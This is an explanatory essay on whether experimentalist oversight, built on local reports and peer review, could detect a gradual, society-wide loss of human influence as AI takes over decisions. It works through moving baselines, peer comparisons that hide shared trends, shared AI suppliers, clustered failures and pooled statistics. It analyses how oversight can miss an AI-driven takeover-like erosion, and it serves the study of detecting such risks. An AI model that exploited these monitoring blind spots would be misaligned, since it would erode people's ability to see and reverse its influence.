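# Can local reporting detect a society-wide erosion of human influence?

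## What are experimentalist oversight and the erosion of human influence?

Experimentalist governance is a way of making rules for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. A central body sets broad goals. Local units, such as firms, agencies, hospitals, ministries or member states, pursue those goals in their own ways and report their results. The participants then compare the results and revise the goals. Scholars of law and politics have described such arrangements in fields as different as drug authorisation, maritime safety and pensions.

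Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover, as AI systems replace human work and judgement in a long series of separate steps, each reasonable on its own terms. Human influence here means people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse what happens in those three areas. Nobody has established that such a loss is under way or will come. Researchers disagree about how likely it is, and some doubt that it is a separate danger at all.

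The ideas of experimentalist oversight and the erosion of human influence come from different literatures. They connect because AI enters society one firm, agency or ministry at a time, and an experimentalist regime gathers its information from such bodies. The regime therefore seems well suited to monitoring this process. It is much less clear whether it could detect a loss of human influence that is small in each body but spread across all of them.

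### Experimentalist governance

The standard account comes from Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, who studied how the European Union makes rules. Beneath a confusing variety of committees, networks and agencies they found one recurring design with four elements:

1. The member states and the EU institutions jointly set framework goals, such as full employment or "good water status", together with measures of progress towards them.
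2. Lower-level units, such as national ministries and regulators, are free to pursue the goals as they see fit.
3. In return for this freedom the units report regularly on their performance, above all on the agreed measures, and take part in a peer review that sets their results beside those of units trying other means.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures themselves, and they admit newcomers whose views have come to seem indispensable.

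Peer review in this sense means comparing results among units that share a goal, not refereeing journal articles. It relies on local reports, in which units tell the centre about their own performance, about incidents or, most relevant here, about their use of AI. Sabel and Zeitlin define the four elements as functions, which many different institutions can perform, so a regime may be experimentalist without using the word, and a body may do little comparing even if it has "peer review" in its title.

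De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, treat the Montreal Protocol as a model of the method. The treaty, in force since 1989, set out to protect the ozone layer from chemicals found in old refrigerators and fire extinguishers. At the start, the parties agreed that the chemicals threatened the ozone layer, but not on how large the danger was or whether industry could find substitutes. They set a first schedule of cuts and committed to reassessing it every four years. Each country reports its annual production, imports and exports of the chemicals. Committees for particular sectors, with members from user industries, regulators and standard setters, visit plants, run pilot projects with new substances, and allow exemptions or more time where no substitute works yet. The parties can then tighten the controls or add substances to the list. A very small secretariat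 mainly pools information and has little power to direct anyone.

In its early years, the Montreal regime also threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed out or failed to comply. De Burca and colleagues call such a threat a "penalty default", meaning an outcome that none of the parties wants but that they face if they refuse to cooperate. The threat keeps reluctant participants involved.

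De Burca and colleagues propose four conditions for the method to succeed, as hypotheses for further research. First, governments must be unable to write a comprehensive set of rules and monitor compliance with it; otherwise they would not need to experiment. Second, they must agree on basic principles. The method does badly where the parties are fighting over who gets what, where no penalty default is available, and where a poor response would do serious and irreversible harm. Third, civil society groups must normally cooperate, by putting problems on the agenda or helping to solve them. Fourth, there must be no key actor that can block the process without risking a penalty. Even when all four conditions hold, they warn, participants can use the process for their own ends, for instance by softening their criticism in exchange for access to decision makers.

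AI meets the first condition easily, because central authorities can rarely predict what a new system will do in a particular hospital or tax office. The hypothesis itself makes the second condition harder to meet.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis and gave its fullest statement in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well. These systems also produce wars and pollution, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

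Two kinds of mechanism keep these systems responsive to people. One is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is implicit and matters more to the argument: the systems need people to function. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company needs staff, who can object, resign or strike. Culture has been constrained too, because a society whose beliefs left its members unable to work would not have lasted.

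AI weakens the second mechanism by removing institutions' need for people. As AI systems come to do work and thinking more cheaply or better than people, the institutions that use them lose a practical reason to attend to human interests. Human influence then depends more on explicit controls, which may not be enough. People can still vote when AI systems draft the laws, advise ministers and administer the results, but their votes determine less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI can worsen existing faults, since a social system that already pursues the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively with a better optimiser. Problems in one domain can also spread to others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters what people buy and vote for. Burdens can also pass from one sector to another without appearing in either sector's reports. The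 end point of this process is a loss of influence that people could not in practice undo.

No step in this argument requires an AI system that schemes against its makers. The systems may do just what their owners ask.

Disempowerment comes in two degrees, relative and absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people may live as well as before, or better, while their share of influence over events shrinks. For example, human wealth could grow every year but count for less and less in an economy that grows much faster. Under absolute disempowerment, people become worse off and can no longer secure what they need from systems that have stopped depending on them. This would eventually show up in incomes, health or deaths. Relative disempowerment could coincide with excellent figures on all three, so an official who watched only those figures could miss it.

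Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice in time and agree to stop. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the sequence in simple terms. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, and a politician adopts AI advisers and wins elections. Competitors see these successes and copy them. The problems appear only later, when a corporate board overrules its AI's advice and the share price falls, or when officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. An organisation that holds back alone bears the full disadvantage of doing so and barely changes the overall trend. Coordination would solve that, but people coordinate through elections, public debate and regulation, which are among the systems they are losing influence over, according to this hypothesis.

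The officials in that story began with delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system. They have since moved to dependence, which means they could no longer do without the system without unacceptable losses. Neither amounts to disempowerment. A hospital depends on its electricity supply but still decides how to treat patients, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end human civilisation or human control of it, cautions that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. It calls the disempowerment of a surviving humanity permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority could survive both losses, with ministers still signing and boards still voting.

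### Objections and replies

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the hypothesis to a general audience in October 2026. The hypothesis remains contested. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain about how likely any version of it is.

The most developed criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as driving change and society as passively following. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues allow for feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence but not for feedback that would slow it. Yet people act on their interpretation of events, whether or not it is accurate, much as depositors who believe that a bank is failing can make it fail. People also organise, as when English textile workers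 broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks a uniform, worldwide decline is improbable because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. He expects branching paths, with reversals and open conflict, and coins the term "social singularity" for a rupture that people bring about because they expect transformative AI, possibly before it exists.

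This objection is fair against scenarios in which nobody ever fights back, but weaker against the more modest claim that influence could erode a long way before anybody does. Jedlička allows that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that influence could erode gradually for an extended period before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The strikers in his examples have leverage because somebody needs their work, but the hypothesis concerns a world in which that need is disappearing. People also have to perceive what is happening before they can resist it, so the corrective feedback he relies on depends partly on the quality of the information that reaches the public. His point about national differences helps experimentalists, because if countries take up AI at different speeds and under different rules,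 peer reviewers can compare them.

A second criticism accepts much of the mechanism but disputes where it leads. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that people will still own capital after their labour has lost its value. Income would then flow to human owners, and consumers with money would still decide which cultural products flourish. Heads of government and of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. The post considers two other dangers more likely: the concentration of power in a few human hands, and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. The author guesses, in rough notes and without a calculation, that the disempowerment of everybody, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about ten times less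 likely than those two.

Owning property or holding office protects people's influence less than it seems to. Property rights depend on the state enforcing them, and pensioners who lose their savings cannot fall back on wages as workers can. Consumers' tastes come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of the culture helps shape demand. Formal power can also separate from real power. The British tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how the government spends it. However, Charles I was executed and James II deposed on the way to that arrangement, which is closer to Jedlička's picture than to a gradual, quiet loss of power. And if influence became concentrated in a few hundred owners of AI systems, the people who had lost their say might take little comfort from the owners being human.

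The same post raises a more awkward objection, that a slow problem leaves time to study it as it unfolds and to respond with better knowledge and tools than anyone has today. So there may be little reason to act now. But that holds only if somebody can see the problem unfolding. The post's attempt at the best case for the hypothesis describes a world in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down the losses, and the few who want candid ones are a shrinking minority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about defence, that declines in human control might be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. Much of the disagreement over urgency is therefore about whether the problem can be detected as it develops.

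### A loss that belongs to the whole

The Montreal Protocol also protects something that belongs to no single country, the ozone layer. But countries reported quantities of chemicals, which can be added up, and expert panels assessed the science separately from these reports. Human influence has no such unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents it as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but only as shorthand. Any actual score would depend on a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and a single score would not show how influence is distributed among people. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators, but there is not yet an agreed set that a regime could adopt.

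People also disagree about the goal for AI. De Burca and colleagues describe participants who broadly know what they want, such as cleaner air or sustainable forests, but are unsure how to get it. With AI, some would think it a grave mistake to keep decisions in human hands once well-aligned systems could make them better. If the hypothesis is right, the erosion could also be irreversible by the time people respond, which is one of the conditions under which experimentalist oversight is least likely to work well.

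Better measures and a firmer consensus would still leave a difficulty in how an experimentalist regime learns. Each unit reports on itself, and peer reviewers look for differences between units. But the hypothesised loss is a feature of many units taken together. It may depend on how much they have delegated in total, how many rely on the same few suppliers, or whether any of them could still reverse the delegation. A ministry that hands its benefit decisions to an AI system can truthfully report fewer errors and shorter queues. A bank can report similar gains for its loans, and a hospital for its waiting lists. None of the three can tell from its own records how much people will still be able to contest or reverse once every ministry, bank and hospital has delegated decisions in this way.

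## How can every local report look acceptable while the whole deteriorates?

Local reports can all look acceptable while the whole deteriorates, even if every report is accurate. Suppose AI systems make 20% of the important decisions at each of 1,000 public agencies, and every agency raises that share by two percentage points a year. Each agency reports its share annually to a central office, and must explain it only if it has risen by more than five points since the last report or differs from the average of its peers by more than five points. No agency ever has to explain its share, because all the shares are the same and rise by only two points a year. After 20 years, the office has received 20,000 accurate reports, AI systems make 60% of the important decisions, and the share left to people has halved from 80% to 40%.

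This may be a good outcome, since delegation is not the same as a loss of influence and the agencies may be making better decisions than before. But nobody chose the figure of 60%, and the rule never prompted anyone to consider it.

The rule misses the rise because its baseline moves every year and comparison with peers removes any change the peers share. The position could also be worse than the 60% figure suggests if the agencies use the same systems, rely on the same emergency help, or pass burdens to other sectors. These five mechanisms explain how a decline could go unnoticed, but they are not evidence that one is happening.

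### Small steps and moving baselines

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn used the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" for outcomes that people produce through many separate choices but might have rejected if offered as a single choice. One of his examples was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Most inhabitants would have preferred to keep the trains, according to *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982). But they ended the service by choosing, one journey at a time, to travel by car, bus or aeroplane.

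Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's arithmetical version of the argument. If a hundred consumers each choose x, the market responds with X, which equals 100x, but the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts in which he [the consumer] exercises his sovereignty". A traveller in Ithaca could choose between the car and the train for one trip, but could not choose whether to have a railway at all. The head of an agency is in a similar position when she decides how to process next year's applications.

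Odum, an environmental scientist, extended the idea to damage that no authority had approved. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshland as owners converted hundreds of small tracts. He thought, without poll evidence, that the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. Losing half over 20 years at a constant rate means losing about 3.4% of the remaining marsh each year. An inspector who compared each year's marsh with the previous year's would have seen only a small change, and a rule requiring an explanation for annual losses above 5% would never have applied.

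The 1,000 agencies escape notice in the same way. If the central office measured each agency against its first report instead of its previous one, all of them would exceed the same five-point limit in the third year, when the share reached 26%. Under the moving baseline, even agencies that added five points a year, much faster than in the example, could go from 20% to 100% in 16 years without exceeding the annual limit.

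Adding up the steps can also understate their effect. A railway needs a minimum number of passengers, so each traveller who switches to a car changes almost nothing until ridership falls below that number. In the Florida Everglades, Odum describes a long series of separate decisions to add one more drainage canal, road, retirement village or well. Together they reduced the flow of water, worsened droughts and encouraged destructive fires, and he could not see how anyone would reverse the result. Delegation could have thresholds too. The step from 58% to 60% might harm an agency far more than the step from 20% to 22%, if it leaves nobody on the staff who can do the work by hand.

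Odum proposed strengthening the higher levels of decision-making, where somebody could address the large question directly. He was not optimistic, because the national environmental agencies often left matters to lower levels by default, and politicians found it easier to rule on a single tract of land than to adopt a plan for a whole region. An experimentalist regime has an advantage in principle, because its participants periodically revisit the framework goals. But they can discuss the total then only if somebody has calculated it.

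### What a comparison with peers removes

The second half of the agencies' rule is a form of peer review, and some simple algebra shows why it fails. Write the result of agency i in year t as

y(i,t) = m(t) + d(i,t)

where m(t) is the part that all agencies share in that year and d(i,t) is the agency's own departure from it. The peer average is m(t) plus the average departure, which can be written D(t). Subtracting the average from the agency's result gives

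y(i,t) − [m(t) + D(t)] = d(i,t) − D(t)

and m(t) has disappeared. It may have doubled or collapsed, and the comparison comes out the same. In the example m(t) is 20 + 2t and every departure is zero, so the comparison yields zero in all 20 years. Variation among the agencies would not help. An agency that starts at 23% and ends at 63% is three points above its peers at both dates.

This subtraction is useful for many purposes. If an influenza epidemic raises deaths in every hospital, a reviewer who wants to know which hospital gives the best care should remove its effect from the figures. Experimentalist regimes learn largely by finding such differences and asking what the better performers do. But the same procedure cannot detect a common trend, meaning a change that affects all units alike.

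*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes this problem in epidemiology. Studies that compare the sick with the healthy can identify a cause only if some people are more exposed to it than others. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude from such studies that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would separate those who fell ill from those who did not. The paper also gives a real example. Within Scotland, where all water is soft, researchers saw no relation between the softness of a town's water and its death rate from heart and circulatory disease. When they extended the comparison to the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more, they found a clear correlation, with a magnitude of 0.67.

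Rose concluded that "why did this person fall ill?" and "why does this population have so much illness?" are separate questions that may have different answers. Blood pressure varied about as much among middle-aged civil servants in London as among Kenyan nomads, but the whole London distribution was higher. A researcher could explain every difference within each group and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. Similarly, a peer reviewer who learns why one ministry has delegated more than another may still not know why all of them delegate more than they used to.

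A cause can also be responsible for most of the harm while explaining little of the variation between individuals. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, gives figures from a long-running study of British civil servants. Smokers accounted for 95% of the lung cancer deaths, but age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it.

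Rules that flag only unusual units can also miss most of a problem when it is spread across many ordinary ones. In data that Rose cites on births with Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over had the highest individual risk but only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies, despite their minimal individual risk, because there were so many more of them. Suppose one of the 1,000 agencies leaps from 20% to 90% in a single year. The rule would flag it, but the leap adds only 0.07 points to the average across all agencies. The ordinary rise of two points, which the rule doesn't flag, adds almost 30 times as much every year.

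Rose advised researchers to look for differences between populations, or for changes within a population over time. Either method would reveal the agencies' common trend, but neither would easily explain it. Comparing an agency with its own past captures m(t), but mixes it with everything else that changed in 20 years. Comparisons between countries are open to a doubt that Marmot describes. In a population that smokes heavily, the people who develop cancer may not be the smokers. Similarly, citizens of a country that delegates heavily may feel powerless for some other reason. An analyst would want to find units that are similar in most respects but adopted AI later. Such comparisons will exist for some time if Jedlička is right that the United States, China and the European Union will take different paths, but not if competition pushes everyone to adopt AI at once.

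### Many users of one system

The share of decisions that agencies delegate does not show whether they all use the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing a system can matter even when it is better than what it replaces and never breaks down.

In their model two firms choose from the same pool of applicants, in random order, and hire one person each. A firm can rely on its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or it can buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters but gives every customer the same list. If both firms buy it, the one that hires second takes the next name on a list that the first firm has already used, so any excellent applicant whom the algorithm underrated is lost to both. A second firm with its own list takes a fresh look. When the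 two methods are equally accurate, the average gain from the fresh look is

E[(p₁ − p₂) × 1(lists disagree)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the true values of the first and second names on the fresh list, and the last term is 1 if the two lists have different people at the top and 0 if they agree. The gain is positive whenever the top name on a list remains a better bet than the second, even after another list has put somebody else first.

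Besides that condition, the theorem requires that a firm does better when the rival choosing before it is less accurate and so leaves better people behind. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their recruiters.

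A small invented case, worked out in one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, makes this concrete. There are three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Recruiters put the outstanding applicant first 52.7% of the time, and the algorithm does so 55.5% of the time. (In this model, known as the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of applicants in the wrong order. The factor is 1.75 for the recruiters and 1.9 for the algorithm.)

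| Who ranks the applicants | A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | 42.6% each |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 44.6% for that firm, 41.7% for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 42.3% each |

If only one firm switches from recruiters to the algorithm, its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant rises from 42.6% to 44.6%. Its rival's chance falls to 41.7%, then rises to 42.3% if it switches too. Both firms can truthfully report that the algorithm outperformed their recruiters and that adopting it was the right decision. Yet both end up slightly below where they started, and the chance that either of them hires the outstanding applicant has fallen from 85.3% to 84.6%. A peer review would show identical results at the two firms, and neither firm's records would show what happened to the applicant they both rejected.

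The loss here is tiny, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. They find a loss of about 4% with two firms and three applicants. With three firms and four applicants, each firm hires someone worth about 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They remark that effects of this size could persist unnoticed. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings, and in one standard model sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

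Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate the danger (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They note that human recruiters also share errors, such as favouring attractive applicants and marking down foreign accents, so the alternative to a shared algorithm is less independent than the model assumes. Firms that would gain from independent information also have a reason to seek it out. And a shared system could combine many independent assessments. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, such a system produced the best hires, separate assessments came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm came last. They are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

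Hedden and Raghavan also dispute the warning in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) that when many institutions share systems or components, the same individuals may get the bad outcome everywhere. They argue that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of applicants will go without a job however firms choose among them, and a shared algorithm changes which applicants those are. It might even make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators have only one ranking to examine.

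This reply works for jobs but less well for decisions where the number of places isn't fixed. A welfare office, for example, can approve everyone who qualifies. If all offices use one model that misreads a certain kind of claim, a claimant who tries another office meets the same error, even though each office's overall error rate may be lower than before. People ordinarily contest decisions by, among other things, seeking a second opinion, and losing that option affects human influence more directly than a slight fall in the quality of hires.

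Sharing a system also changes how failures cluster. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve authors writing in a personal capacity, model a large number of AI agents built on one underlying model. They write the harm that agent k does in a given period as

L(k) = a(k) × J + e(k)

where J is a shock common to all the agents, a(k) is the agent's sensitivity to it, and e(k) is harm from its own unrelated mishaps. As the number of agents grows, the mishaps average out. The shock does not.

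In their illustration, the shock occurs in 3% of periods and adds one unit of harm per agent, while mishaps add 0.15 units on average, so the expected harm is 0.18. But the worst 5% of periods include every period with a shock. Three-fifths of them therefore have one, and their average harm is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. If each agent instead had an independent 3% chance of a shock, a very large group would average about 0.18 even in its worst periods. An individual agent's record would look the same in either case, with a serious failure in 3% of periods. An analyst could tell the two cases apart only by comparing the agents' records to see whether the failures fell on the same dates.

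Using different suppliers might not prevent such clustering. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that share no model but imitate one another, weakly in normal times and strongly under stress. Average harm is then about 0.17, but it is about 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods. They assume rather than observe that imitation strengthens under stress, and none of their figures comes from a real market. Whatever the exact numbers, no agent can report how closely the agents' failures coincide, because that is a property of the group.

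Comparing institutions with their peers would have a further limit where one model serves several sectors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how biased outputs from a leading language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Employers who compare themselves with other employers, and banks with other banks, would see the common trend as normal. Hacker and colleagues treat harm to a whole institution or society, beyond the total harm to individuals, as one mark of systemic risk.

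### Plans that rely on the same help

A unit that delegates an important task will usually have a plan in case the system fails. That plan may be sound on its own but useless once everyone else's plans are taken into account.

Ten hospitals in a coastal city might each have a contract with the same ambulance company, which promises each hospital 20 vehicles for an evacuation but owns only 60. An inspector at any one hospital would find a valid contract for enough vehicles, and the plan would work if a burst pipe flooded that building alone. If a hurricane threatened all ten, they would call for 200 ambulances and get 60. Even an inspector who made no errors at any hospital would miss the shortfall, because it is visible only in the company's full list of contracts.

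AI suppliers could be in the same position as the ambulance company. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, discusses financial firms in the United Kingdom, which must set a limit on how much disruption to each important service they can tolerate and show that they could stay within it. He argues that when a sector builds its services on the same few models, it acquires a dependency that no firm can see or remove on its own. A bank might keep a second AI supplier in reserve and show that it could stay within its limit. But if every bank has named the same reserve supplier, or if the main and reserve suppliers rent their computers from the same cloud company, the banks' plans may all fail on the same day.

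A fallback is also useless until somebody realises it is needed. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. This can happen because the cases it handles have changed or because the supplier has altered the model. Monitoring that checks only for interruptions will miss this. A supplier's update may worsen many customers' results at the same time, and comparing those customers with each other will not reveal the decline.

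The fallback that matters most for gradual disempowerment is a return to human decision-makers. One agency among the 1,000 can reasonably plan on this, since it could recruit experienced officials from the other 999. The plan gets weaker every year as the others also delegate to AI and employ fewer such officials. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills may decline faster than work is automated, because people and firms stop investing in training for work they expect AI to take over. An agency that delegates to AI can therefore become dependent on it without changing anything. Its statement that it could return to manual processing within six months may have been accurate when it was written, but nothing that happens inside the agency will prompt anyone to correct it.

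### Burdens that move between sectors

A loss can also move from one sector's figures into another's, even when the two share no task or supplier. Suppose a welfare agency automates its decisions and halves its waiting time. Claimants who cannot understand a refusal go to advice charities, ask their doctors for supporting letters, and appeal to the courts. The courts, with more cases than they can hear, buy an AI system to sort them. The agency reports shorter queues, and a year later so do the courts. Neither reports that a claimant now has to get past two automated systems to reach a person with the power to change the decision.

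Kulveit and colleagues take this argument further, suggesting that the remedy for a problem in one sector can weaken people's position in another. If AI takes over paid work and wages fall, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income, which keeps household finances looking healthy. But the government then no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and they depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which draw their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their populations. Statistics on household income would include the payments but would not show the change in bargaining power.

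They find the same pattern in the regulation of culture. A state could protect people from harmful AI-made culture by regulating it, but officials would then have more power over what citizens read and believe. Citizens could guard against that by tightening democratic control of the state, but this would leave the state more exposed to whatever was changing the culture.

This part of the argument is theoretical, and there are reasons to doubt its strength. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on state payments and remain a powerful group of voters. But they are a minority supported by working taxpayers, and they built up their claims while they were working. It is unclear whether a whole population living on state payments could keep the same influence. A finance ministry and an electoral commission could not find out by exchanging their current reports, because neither collects data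 on how much voters depend on the government they are judging.

### What a total would reveal

The easiest improvement for the 1,000 agencies is to combine their reports. A clerk who kept the first year's reports and averaged each new set would see the share rise from 20% to 60%, using only numbers the agencies had already submitted. This addresses both the small steps and the moving baseline, and it shows the size of the common trend. Pooling can also reveal effects too small to detect in any one agency's record. The agencies would need to agree on what counts as an important decision and keep that definition for 20 years. The clerk would also need a way to weight the agencies, since an office that rules on asylum claims should not count the same as one that issues parking permits.

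Two very different situations could still produce the same total, and even the same 20,000 reports. In both, AI systems make 60% of important decisions. In one, the agencies use dozens of unrelated systems, officials regularly practise doing the work themselves, and a citizen can appeal a refusal to a person able to overturn it. In the other, all the agencies use one model, the experienced officials have left, and appeals go back to that model.

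Some of the missing information already exists but is scattered across organizations. Each agency knows its own supplier, so a shared register could show how many use the same one. The ambulance company knows how many vehicles it has promised. Other information doesn't exist until somebody produces it. To learn how often different systems make the same mistakes, an analyst would have to run the same cases through several of them. Failures that cluster in time are also ambiguous because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, aggregate data cannot separate the effects of a common cause, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that imitate one another. Telling these apart would require deliberately varying conditions, such as which agents can communicate. The agencies' claims that they could go back to human decisions also remain untested until many of them try it at once.

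Burdens that move between sectors are the hardest to detect by adding up local reports, because the sectors have no common measure. If waits get shorter at a welfare agency but longer at an advice charity, comparing the two waits doesn't measure human influence. An investigator would have to follow the same people from the agency to the charity and then to court, and find out whether any of them could still get a wrong decision changed.

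## What can be detected by pooling local reports?

Pooling reports can reveal a change far too small for any one agency to notice, and a few dozen complaints can be enough to identify a badly affected group. But averaging the reports removes only the errors that reporters make independently of one another, and people cannot report a harm they don't recognise.

### Averaging many imperfect reports

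The 1,000 agencies in the earlier example knew exactly what share of their important decisions AI systems made. Real agencies could only estimate this share, because they would have to judge which decisions are important and whether an official who approves an AI recommendation in ten seconds has made the decision herself. Suppose each agency's annual estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 8 points of the true share.

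Each agency's true share still rises by 2 points a year. An agency measures the rise by subtracting one uncertain figure from another. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the change that chance alone would produce) is √2 × 8, or 11.3 points. The true rise is only 18% of that, so in a typical year about 430 of the 1,000 agencies would report that the share had fallen.

The central office can do much better by averaging the reports. If the errors are independent, figures that are too high largely cancel those that are too low. The standard error of the change in the average is then 11.3 divided by √1,000, or 0.36 points. The 2-point rise is about 5.6 times as large, so the office could be confident of it after one year. An agency that could only compare its own new figures with its first would have to wait about 12 years for the accumulated rise to reach twice its standard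 error.

The best argument for using local reports to look for a slow, general change is that rough figures are enough, provided there are many of them and their errors are unrelated. The reporting agencies don't need precise instruments or any idea of what is happening elsewhere.

### Errors that agencies share

Agencies often make the same errors, however. The central office may reword its guidance on what counts as an important decision, or a supplier may change how its record-keeping software logs approvals at hundreds of agencies. Let s be the standard deviation of each agency's error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agencies in the same year, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If the errors are also unrelated from one year to the next, the variance of the year-on-year change in the average of n agencies is

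2s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The 2 is there because both years' figures contain errors. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. As more agencies report, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change.

| Reports used | Standard error of the yearly change | Size of the 2-point rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 11.3 points | 0.18 |
| 1,000 agencies, r = 0 | 0.36 points | 5.6 |
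| 1,000 agencies, r = 0.01 | 1.2 points | 1.7 |
| 1,000 agencies, r = 0.1 | 3.6 points | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 agencies, r = 0.1 | 3.6 points | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes 1,000 reports about as informative as ten independent ones, though it is too weak for anyone comparing two agencies' records to notice. Recruiting another 999,000 agencies would add almost no information. The office would learn more by sending separate auditors, whose errors were independent, to the same 128 agencies in both years. Even if each auditor were no more accurate than the agencies, the standard error would fall to one point, half the size of the rise.

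Waiting also helps if the shared error goes up and down at random. The accumulated rise is 8 points after four years, more than twice the standard error of 3.6, and 40 points after 20 years. Such an error would delay detection by a few years.

A shared error that drifts in one direction is more serious. Officials might gradually stop thinking of familiar tools as AI, just as few people now call a spell-checker AI. If this lowered the reported share by a further 2 points each year, the reported average would stay at 20% while the true figure climbed to 60%. Statistical analysis of the reports alone could not recover the difference.

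### Finding the group that is harmed most

An average can also conceal harm that falls mainly on a few people. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a method for finding such people from individual complaints. Each person who complains may be unable to tell whether their own bad experience is part of a pattern.

The method needs a database of reports about one particular system, such as a lender's algorithm or a vaccine. It also needs to know what share of the people who deal with that system belongs to each group, where a group can be any combination of characteristics, such as men aged 18 to 29. Call this share μ⁰, and call the group's share of the reports μ. The test looks for evidence that

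μ > β × μ⁰

where β is a multiple that the database's administrator chooses. If β is 1.75, the test flags a group that makes up 10% of borrowers once there is strong evidence that it accounts for more than 17.5% of complaints.

Such a group may have suffered more harm, or its members may simply complain more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two with the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. By Bayes' rule,

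μ/μ⁰ = (relative risk) × (the group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ the population's)

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population. If the left side is at least β, and the last factor is no more than some number b, then the relative risk must be at least β/b. In the authors' example, a test establishes that a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. If no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above average, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average. The reports cannot supply the value of b. Somebody has to assume it or find it out another way.

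The administrator will want to check the database after every report, but anyone who keeps repeating an ordinary statistical test will eventually get a false alarm by luck. One of the paper's two solutions works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from the suspected group. If the group is not over-represented by the factor β, the odds are never in the gambler's favour, and a theorem limits the chance of ever turning 1 into K to at most 1/K. With 29 groups, the administrator flags a group when the gambler's total for it reaches 290, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, however often she checks.

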